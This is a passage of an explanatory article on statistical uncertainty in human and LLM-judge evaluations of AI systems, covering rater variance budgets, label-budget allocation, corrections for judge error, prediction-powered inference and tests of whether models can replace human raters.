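Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the leaders had lost to a system ranked 43rd or lower. The Bradley-Terry model gives such upsets a very low probability, so they have a large effect on its estimates.

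This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the method searches for the most damaging votes, and losing two at random would hardly ever matter. If removing two votes swaps the leaders, they were almost tied, which a confidence interval for the gap would also show. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games also changed the top team. The two-vote result is still a good reason not to announce a winner on such a small lead.

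The ranking from MT-bench, in which experts compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its top-ranked system required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert voters and the question design explain this. But MT-bench compared only six systems, and with fewer systems, the top two are less likely to be almost equal. Collecting votes from experts and ordinary users on the same pairs of answers would help separate these explanations.

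## The uncertainty of a system's score and the number of items and raters

The estimates of how many votes a leaderboard needs assumed that every vote is independent. This assumption may be reasonable when thousands of strangers vote a few times each, but it fails when five people each judge 500 replies, because one strict person lowers 500 labels. Metrologists handle such effects with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of uncertainty and its size.

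### A budget for one score

Suppose five raters each mark the same 500 replies as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and 64 per cent of the 2,500 labels are "helpful". The company splits the variance of the labels as described earlier and gets 0.10 for items, 0.01 for raters and 0.12 for the residual. A rater variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.10, so one rater might call 54 per cent of replies helpful and another 74 per cent.

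Averaging shrinks each component according to how many independent draws of it the average contains:

variance of the score = item variance/N + rater variance/K + residual variance/(NK)

| Source | Component | Divided by | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.10 | 500 | 0.000200 | 9% |
| Raters | 0.01 | 5 | 0.002000 | 89% |
| Residual | 0.12 | 2,500 | 0.000048 | 2% |
| Total | | | 0.002248 | 100% |

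The standard error, the square root of the total, is 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. Raters have the smallest variance component but contribute almost all of the uncertainty, because there are only five of them.

A common shortcut is to average the labels for each reply and divide the standard deviation of those 500 averages by √500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for question-and-answer tests of language models, treating the questions as a random sample from all those the test could have included. Here it gives √((0.10 + 0.12/5)/500), or 0.016, a third of the full figure. It leaves out the uncertainty from the raters' strictness because the same five people contribute to every average, so their strictness moves all 500 averages together without adding to their spread. Treating all 2,500 labels as independent would give an even smaller standard error,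 0.010.

With the item-only error bar, the company would report a 95 per cent interval of 61 to 67 per cent. The full standard error gives 55 to 73 per cent. This is still slightly too narrow, because the usual coverage factor of 2 assumes that the standard error is well known, and most of this one is estimated from differences between five people. A more appropriate factor of about 2.6 widens the interval to 52 to 76 per cent.

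Judging more replies would barely reduce the standard error. With five raters, it would still be 4.5 points even if they judged unlimited replies, whereas ten raters judging the same 500 replies would lower it to 3.5.

The measurand determines which lines belong in the uncertainty budget. If the five raters are the company's policy team and "helpful" means helpful in their judgement, their strictness is part of what is being measured, so the rater line is removed and 0.016 is the right figure. If the raters represent users in general, the rater line has to stay.

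A model's errors on different items can also be correlated. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this correlation raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

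### A separate line for bias

The formula covers errors that average out as N and K grow. A bias shared by the whole rater pool does not average out, so the company has to estimate it separately and add it to the uncertainty budget without dividing it by N or K.

Suppose experts recheck a random sample of replies and find that the crowd's rate of "helpful" is 3 points too high, with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The company subtracts 3 points from the score and adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the variance. The standard error rises only from 4.7 to 5.1 points. In a larger study, the bias correction would account for more of the remaining uncertainty. If 100 raters had each judged 10,000 replies, the standard error from sampling would be 1.0 points, and the uncertainty of the correction would raise it to 2.3.

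Without a reference, the company can only judge how large the bias might be. If it believes the bias is within 5 points either way and has no reason to favour any value in that range, the GUM's convention is to enter 5/√3, or 2.9 points. Publishing this line separately lets a reader who finds the figure optimistic substitute another. Definitional uncertainty is harder to express as a standard error, so if "helpful" has two defensible meanings, it is clearer to report a score for each.

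### Comparing two systems

A company comparing two chatbots can remove much of this uncertainty by having the same raters judge both. A rater who is 10 points stricter than average lowers both scores by 10 points, so the difference between them stays the same. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), in which language models do the rating, distinguishes absolute error from relative error. Absolute error includes the raters' general strictness and matters for claims such as "64 per cent of replies are helpful". Relative error matters for rankings and includes only effects that differ between the things being measured, whether those effects come from raters or other conditions.

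The budget for a difference therefore needs finer components than a study of one system can supply. Suppose 0.008 of the rater variance is general strictness and 0.002 is raters' leanings towards one chatbot or the other. Suppose also that 0.06 of the item variance comes from prompts that are hard for both chatbots and 0.04 from prompts that suit one better. When the chatbots share prompts and raters, only the second part of each remains:

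variance of the difference = 2 × (0.04/N + 0.002/K + 0.12/(NK))

The table shows the standard error of the difference with 500 prompts and five raters for each chatbot.

| Prompts | Raters | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 6.7 |
| Same | Different | 6.5 |
| Different | Same | 3.6 |
| Same | Same | 3.2 |

A gap of 10 points would be well within chance if each chatbot had its own prompts and raters, but clear if they shared both. In this example nearly all the gain comes from sharing raters. In tests without raters, the gain comes from the questions. Miller gives the formula for two systems that answer the same ones:

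standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation is between the two systems' scores on individual questions. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Using the same raters for every system doesn't cancel their preferences for particular systems, so the ratings of the Bangla emoji summaries could not support a general ranking.

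### Spending a fixed budget

Labels cost money, so a team usually has to choose between more items and more labels per item. Let B be the number of labels it can afford, so that N = B/K. If a different person supplies every label, strictness averages out along with the residual, and the variance of a plain average is

(item variance + (rater variance + residual variance)/K)/N

Replacing N with B/K turns this into

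K × item variance/B + (rater variance + residual variance)/B

Only the first term depends on K, and it grows with K, so one label per item is best. A second label on the same reply reduces the noise in one verdict, but a label on a new reply also samples more of the chatbot's behaviour.

The answer changes if the same K raters judge every item, because a small K then means few raters. The best K in that case is √(B × rater variance/item variance), where B is the total number of labels. This is about 16 for 2,500 labels and the components above. A third option is to divide the items among a larger group of raters, with one label per item. The rater variance is then divided by the total number of raters, whatever K is.

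| How the company spends 2,500 labels | Items | Labels per item | People | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people judge every item | 500 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Sixteen people judge every item | 156 | 16 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Five people share the items | 2,500 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Fifty people share the items | 2,500 | 1 | 50 | 1.7 |
| A new person gives every label | 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.6 |
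| A new person gives every label | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1.0 |

Going from five raters to fifty reduces the uncertainty far more than any change in K. The calculation assumes that raters have equal workloads. If one of the fifty supplied half the labels, the rater line would be about as large as with four raters sharing the work equally.

Items also cost money when somebody has to write them or run an expensive system to produce them. If a new item costs c times as much as a label, and a different person gives each label, the best K is √(c × (rater variance + residual variance)/item variance). The best K here is about 3.6 when c is 10.

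*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for answer keys. The proof concerns two systems that sort items into two categories, where one system is slightly more accurate than the other. Each label is right with a probability above a half, and the team picks whichever system matches more labels. If the labeling budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better system. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes by computer and found no convincing exception for small budgets.

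Labels matter here only on items where the two systems disagree. If a label is right with probability q, label errors shrink the expected gap between the systems to 2q − 1 times its true size. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies the expected gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is always below 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items, with one label each, reduces the noise relative to the gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

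For example, suppose two systems are 80 and 85 per cent accurate, their errors are unrelated, and labels are right 80 per cent of the time. With 1,500 labels, the better system scores higher about 98 per cent of the time if each label is for a different item, and about 95 per cent of the time if 500 items get three labels each.

The theorem can fail if raters' errors favour the worse system, for instance because that system learned the raters' habits from the same labels. It covers only two categories and effectively assumes that raters are drawn afresh for each label. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for teams that want to know a system's exact accuracy rather than which system is better, because errors in single labels lower every system's measured accuracy.

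### Measures that compare distributions

Some teams want a system to predict how raters will disagree, and they score it by the distance between its prediction and the share of raters who gave each label. A single rater's label for an item is a poor estimate of those shares, and adding more items does not always compensate for having too few raters per item.

Suppose 60 per cent of people find each of many remarks offensive. One system predicts 60 per cent and another predicts 100 per cent. With one label per remark, the observed share of offensive labels is always 0 or 1. The first system's average error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the second system's is 0.40. The worse system therefore gets the better score, and adding remarks would only make that result more certain. With 25 labels per remark, the first system's error falls to about 0.08, while the second's stays at 0.40.

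If the team instead measures distance by squaring the differences, noise in the labels adds the same amount to both systems' average errors. The first system then wins even with one label per remark, by 0.24 to 0.40. A team that can collect only a few labels per item may do better by changing its distance measure than by using fewer items.

### Simulations of N and K

Four related studies use simulation to examine such choices. Homan and Welty worked on all four, and the later ones build on the first one's simulator, so their findings are not independent.

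Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built that simulator to check p-values. It gives each of 1,000 items its own distribution of ratings between 0 and 1, then draws five ratings per item as the human reference. System A's ratings are five more draws per item from the same distributions, so it is as good as a second group of raters. System B's ratings are drawn from distributions shifted by random amounts. Since the simulator can generate any number of test sets, they could compare the p-value estimated from a single test set with the true one. They tried eight measures, six ways of resampling the data and five sizes of shift. With shifts of up to 0.05, the estimate from resampling items and using only the first rating of each was off by 0.063 even with the best measure. That error is larger than 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. When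 they resampled items and kept all five ratings, the estimate from the best measure was within 0.002 of the true p-value. They did not vary N and K.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to seven real datasets. For many common measures, 5 to 10 labels per item were too few to distinguish system A from system B reliably. With 1,000 items, mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's ratings and the human average for each item, required at least 25 labels per item, or 25,000 in total. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 labels per item could improve the result. A measure that counted the items on which each system came closer to the human average gained more from extra items, because small changes in the ratings rarely change which system is closer.

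In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulator to categorical labels and tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with K from 1 to 500. Accuracy compares each system's most common label for an item with the most common human label. Total variation adds up the differences between the shares of labels in each category. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance when they mixed 30 per cent noise into system B's probabilities, and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. The last column gives the number of items that the budget allows at that K.

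| Dataset | Accuracy: labels (K) | Total variation: labels (K) | Items left for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 6 |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 1 |

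On every dataset, at least one measure reached significance with 1,000 labels or fewer, usually with K above 10. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, that teams often need more than ten raters per item, but that more items are generally better for a team that only wants to match the majority vote.

A bigger difference between simulated systems takes fewer labels to detect, which helps explain why 1,000 labels were enough here when Homan and colleagues needed 25,000. Their main results used distortions of 0.05 and 0.1, while the table above uses 0.3, although the two scales are not identical. A budget of 1,000 labels is therefore not a general guide for systems that are close together.

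The advantage of a large K is also less consistent than it appears in the table. In one simulation with 2,500 labels based on the toxicity data, system A beat system B on total variation in 86 per cent of runs with K = 1, 77 per cent with K = 10 and 87 per cent with K = 250, so one label per item did about as well as 250. On accuracy, A's share of wins fell from 86 per cent with K = 1 to 65 per cent with K = 10 and 23 per cent with K = 250, partly because ties are common when there are only ten items.

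These simulations treated the labels on different items as independent, as if no rater judged more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They built new datasets by resampling real labels and created a worse system by changing 30 per cent of the labels at random. In the toxicity data, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. When the researchers drew raters separately for each comment, they needed 500 labels to find a significant difference in accuracy. When they drew whole batches and kept each rater's labels together, they needed 2,500. The best K was 1 in both cases. They tested only certain numbers of labels, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

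For the DICES conversations, which every rater had judged, keeping each rater's labels together raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 at 5,000 labels. When the difference between the systems was smaller, 25,000 labels were enough to detect it if the researchers ignored which rater gave each label, but 50,000 were too few if they took this into account. This fits the uncertainty budget, in which a rater's strictness doesn't average out over the items that rater judges.

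### A test with real systems

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a different conclusion about K. They used real outputs from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, counting one human translation in each set as a system. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators from a pool of six or seven judged each translation, giving nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

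The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They called a design stable if a repeat of the study usually preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater helped even more. For English–German, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without restriction, as expected from the budget for a difference. Adjusting each rater's scores to have the same average and spread helped mainly when the design was poor.

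Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but dividing it very unequally did so for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall, so a study in which one rater did most of the work tended to produce the same ranking whichever rater it was. A stable ranking can still reflect a bias that the raters share.

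### Whether measure and design explain the conflict

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from the use of different measures. Riley and colleagues averaged scores, and the formula for a plain average favours one label per item. Dorner and Hardt found the same for accuracy, and so did *Forest vs Tree* on most of its real datasets. The evidence for many labels per item (a large K) comes mainly from mean absolute error, total variation and similar measures, which depend on estimating each item's average or distribution well.

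Study design explains some of the remaining difference between the findings. Riley and colleagues tested only one and two ratings per item, and their raters were trained professionals with detailed guidelines. They can't rule out that 20 ratings per item would help on a more subjective task. They also warn that other kinds of evaluation may have different patterns of noise.

But a small K was not always best for accuracy. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled the real labels, the best K for accuracy was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with 1 and 2 in *Forest vs Tree*. The two studies used the same source data but simulated labels and noise differently. It is therefore too simple to say that accuracy needs one label and distributions need many.

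A more serious problem is that all four simulation studies use human or simulated human labels as their "models" instead of output from AI systems. System A is a fresh draw of these labels, and system B is the same with added noise. This affects the results in two ways.

First, each simulated system gives several labels per item, and in most of the experiments on N and K, the number of labels it gives rises with K. The most common of 100 noisy labels is usually the right one, so B's errors are less visible when K is larger. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that this lets B catch up on accuracy. A real chatbot's answers don't improve when the company hires more raters. Dorner and Hardt keep the systems fixed, so their result is better evidence that comparisons of accuracy need few labels per item.

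Second, the noise is spread across all the items, so B tends to be worse than A on every item. Real systems have different strengths. One chatbot may be better at medical questions and the other at jokes, and a sample of eight prompts could easily contain too many of either. Suppose the true gap between two systems averages 5 points but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. With eight prompts, the standard error is 30/√8, or about 11 points, even if unlimited raters judge each one. We can therefore learn little about real comparisons from the results in the table that leave between one and eight items.

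Pandita, Korn and colleagues could not afford to check their recommendations against newly collected labels. A good test would be to collect dozens of labels on each of several hundred items for several real systems, then repeat the collection with new raters. Researchers could then see which combinations of N and K predicted the second set of results for each measure.

### Planning a study from a pilot

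Until such a test exists, a team can base its choice on a pilot with its own items, raters and systems. The steps below use the company's comparison of two chatbots.

1. Choose the measurand, the measure and the smallest difference that would change a decision. The company wants to know which chatbot its users would find more helpful, will compare average labels, and would switch chatbots for a gain of 5 points.

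2. Have every pilot rater judge every item from both systems. Ten raters judge both chatbots' replies to 50 prompts, which takes 1,000 labels, and the company records who gave each one. Dorner and Hardt also recommend several labels per item at this stage, to reveal ambiguities in the task. If the company then rewrites the instructions, it has changed the instrument and needs a new pilot.

3. Estimate the components of the difference. For each rater and prompt, the company subtracts one chatbot's label from the other's. It then splits the variance of these differences, and gets 0.08 for prompts, 0.004 for raters and 0.24 for the residual.

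4. Set a target for the standard error. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap at the 5 per cent level, the standard error must be no more than the gap divided by 2.8. For 5 points that is 1.8 points, or a variance of about 0.00032.

5. Compare designs. Raters alone contribute 0.004 divided by their number, so fewer than 13 people can't reach the target with any number of prompts. With 40 people and one rater per prompt, who judges both replies, the company needs about 1,460 prompts and 2,920 labels. With five raters per prompt, it needs only 585 prompts but 5,850 labels. The second design makes sense only if prompts are expensive or the company also wants to study disagreement.

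6. Allow for error in the pilot. With ten raters, the true rater variance could plausibly be anywhere from half to more than three times the estimate. If it is double, the first design needs about 2,690 prompts. Recruiting 80 people instead of 40 would compensate without any extra labels.

7. Simulate if the measure is not a plain average. Homan and colleagues fit a statistical model to existing labels and generate new datasets with different values of N and K. The company can instead resample its pilot, drawing whole raters and whole prompts so that each person's habits stay together. It should use the chatbots' real outputs, not human labels with added noise. As a check, it can compare two samples of replies from the same chatbot, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. About 5 per cent of such comparisons should come out significant at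 the 5 per cent level. A much higher rate means that the method understates the uncertainty.

8. Reserve some of the money for bias. The company has experts recheck a random sample of each chatbot's replies, since a bias that affects both equally cancels in the comparison but one that favours either does not. Once the main labels are in, it recalculates every line of the budget from them and publishes the lines with the result.

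## Human labels as the reference for automated judges

The chatbot company could pay people to label 10,000 replies, or it could have a large language model (LLM) grade them at a fraction of the cost. Many developers now choose the model, which researchers call an LLM judge. They test the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a smaller set of replies. The human labels then calibrate a second instrument, so any errors in them affect every score based on the judge.

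### Correcting the judge's rate

Suppose the judge flags 14 per cent of the replies as harmful. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity 0.9, so it catches 80 per cent of harmful replies and passes 90 per cent of harmless ones. The company can use the correction described earlier for a human rater, rearranged:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04/0.7, or 5.7 per cent. About two thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms.

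Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six systems closer to the human ones, but the 95 per cent intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

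The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it magnifies small errors when the judge is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this is especially risky when a team measures the judge's error rates on one system and reuses them for another. Suppose two chatbots both give harmful replies 10 per cent of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.9 for the first but 0.85 for the second, because it more often mistakes the second chatbot's style for harm. It flags 17 per cent of the first chatbot's replies and 21.5 per cent of the second's. If the team corrects both rates with the first chatbot's figures, it gets 10 and 16.4 per cent, so the correction widens the gap even though the true rates are equal.

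Fiedler found a real case where a judge's error rates differed between models, in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence.

### When the human labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. Suppose instead that the company's raters miss 10 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated to the judge's. The table shows what the company would conclude, on average, about the same judge and the same 10,000 replies.

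| Human labels used to check the judge | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Corrected rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Errors, random sample of replies | 0.47 | 0.90 | 9.9 |
| Errors, sample in which half the replies are harmful | 0.76 | 0.83 | −4.5 |

With a random sample, the corrected rate of 9.9 per cent is the rate the raters would have reported if they had labelled all 10,000 replies. The correction replaces the judge's errors with the raters' errors. The judge also appears much less accurate than it is, because nearly half the replies that raters call harmful are harmless, and the judge correctly passes most of them.

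If half the replies in the sample are harmful, labels from the same raters produce a negative rate, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the sample's mix of harmful and harmless replies to narrow the interval. They argue that the correction stays unbiased even if the replies being evaluated have a different mix. Both the recommendation and the argument depend on accurate human labels.

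Mistakes are harder to notice when the raters and the judge both make them. Suppose 3 per cent of replies are harmful but sound confident, and both the raters and the judge pass them. The company will count these verdicts as correct, and its corrected estimate of the harmful rate will be three percentage points too low, however many labels it adds. Shared mistakes are more likely when raters secretly use language models.

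### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to combine a small human-labelled sample with many automated labels. It adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all replies + (human rate − judge's rate in the sample)

For example, raters label 200 replies drawn at random from 10,000 and find 6 per cent harmful, while the judge flags 14.5 per cent of the same 200. The judge flags 14 per cent of all 10,000, so the estimate is 14 + (6 − 14.5) = 5.5 per cent. The estimate is slightly below the raters' 6 per cent because the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that harmful replies were slightly overrepresented in the sample.

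A later version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and gives the judge's information a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

The method chooses the judge's weight, λ, to reduce the variance, so λ is near zero for a useless judge. The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 random human labels and 10,000 judge labels when 5.7 per cent of replies are harmful.

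| Method | Judge with sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | Judge with sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Correction for judge error | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| PPI++ | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The company would do better to ignore the weaker judge's 10,000 labels than to correct them. PPI++ adds about as much precision as 55 extra human labels would. Using the better judge halves the standard error.

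Lee and colleagues found that their correction beats human labels alone only when the automated judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even when the true rate is 50 per cent, and about 0.95 when it is 5.7 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although one was on AlpacaEval, another test.

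Prediction-powered inference can work with an inaccurate judge, but it assumes that the average difference between human and judge labels is the same in the sample as in the full set. Random sampling ensures this on average. If half the sample were harmful, the judge would miss more cases than it wrongly flagged, and the method would raise 14 per cent to 19 per cent. The judge and its instructions must also stay the same, and the usual confidence intervals need a reasonably large sample of human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals stayed reliable when the judge treated two systems differently, but this required human labels for each system. Like the correction, the method estimates the result that human labelling would give, including any errors in the labels.

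### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A team that needs individual labels, rather than an overall rate, has to decide whether a model can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon and colleagues, 2025) leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person did. The margin allowed in this comparison depends on the type of rater. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, models could sometimes replace people, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

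The test requires every rater to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor without this requirement, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets did not meet. The new test repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may grow by up to a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. The model passes if the fall in alpha stays within this limit in at least 95 per cent of the resamples.

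Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, and 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35 per cent). When they used the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, 95 passed (47 per cent). The higher figure may partly reflect luck, because each combination had five chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

A model that passes the test may still be a poor replacement for human raters. The test allows a wider margin when raters disagree more, so noisy raters make it easier to pass. A model that shares the raters' bias can also pass. The test replaces only one label per item, but a company that replaces all its raters with one model has no other raters to average out that model's severity. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass without matching the views of a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately.

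Both tests become harder to interpret when an item has several acceptable labels. Suppose raters would accept either "safe" or "unsafe" for a bleak poem, but the form allows only one answer and most choose "safe". A judge that labels the poem "unsafe" loses a point, even though the raters would have accepted that label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how the question format, the rule for combining ratings and the measure of agreement affect which judge is chosen. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34 per cent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

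The comparison also assumes that people and models did the same task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes a case where they did not, involving SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries. The SummEval raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries shown together. Later studies used these ratings to validate automated judges that were given only one or two summaries, sometimes with a different definition of fluency or a scale from 1 to 100. These differences could produce a low correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings, and even a high correlation would not show that the human ratings were valid.

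### Research proposals and the limits of human agreement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knew which projects would succeed, so the reference was the opinion of ten researchers with six months to four years of relevant experience. The researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

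At first, another researcher agreed with a given preference only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. They then required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores on the five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they combined scores from different people and estimated agreement at 77 per cent. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

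The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the reference on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, with a 95 per cent interval of about 50 to 70 per cent. If the human estimate is independent, the 17-point gap between it and the model's result has an interval of about 4 to 30 points. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the pairs involve only 50 proposals, some used up to ten times.

Imperfect agreement between researchers also limits what a high score would mean. Suppose one proposal in every pair is better, and researchers err independently and equally often. If each is right about 87 per cent of the time, two researchers will agree 77 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would then score only about 87 per cent, and Fable 5's 60 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64 per cent. If a future model scored 85 per cent, we could not tell from that score alone whether it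 was better than the researchers or had learned their habits.

The researchers' discussions suggest that their disagreements came from both mistakes and differences in judgement. Misreading by one researcher accounted for 17 per cent of disagreements. Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave accounted for 23 per cent, and different weights on qualities such as importance and novelty for 21 per cent. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not resolve a disagreement about how much novelty matters.

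Fable 5's errors were also uneven. It matched the human label on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web.

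Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The models' ability to judge research may have lagged behind their other abilities, or they may disagree with these particular researchers for good reasons.

A test based on outcomes avoids that ambiguity. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight research problems while a separate AI agent wrote the code, then scored the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts with less than half the computing. Designing experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so the two findings are compatible.

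### What automated judges can and cannot supply

The clearest advantage of an automated judge is its low cost. A company that can afford only 200 human labels can still use an automated judge to examine thousands of replies, including rare kinds that a small human sample would miss. If the company keeps the model version, instructions and settings fixed, it can also use the same judge to grade this year's replies and last year's, which is hard to arrange with crowd workers. But a judge that is consistent under fixed conditions may still be sensitive to small changes. In *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

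Combining several models can remove some of the errors that individual models make. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd for Ground Truth Approximation in Content Analysis*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) substituted the majority vote of eleven models for human reference labels. The vote matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.987 when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, but did worse at classifying why scientists cite a paper. De-Marcos et al. stress that agreement between models does not imply validity, because models can share mistakes, and they recommend combining models from different developers to reduce that risk.

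For a question such as whether a reply gives the correct dose, a model can judge as well as a person or better, and evaluators can check its judgment against medical evidence. A model may also predict well how many British wheelchair users would find a remark demeaning, but its prediction doesn't count as a report of their views, and evaluators can test it only by asking them.
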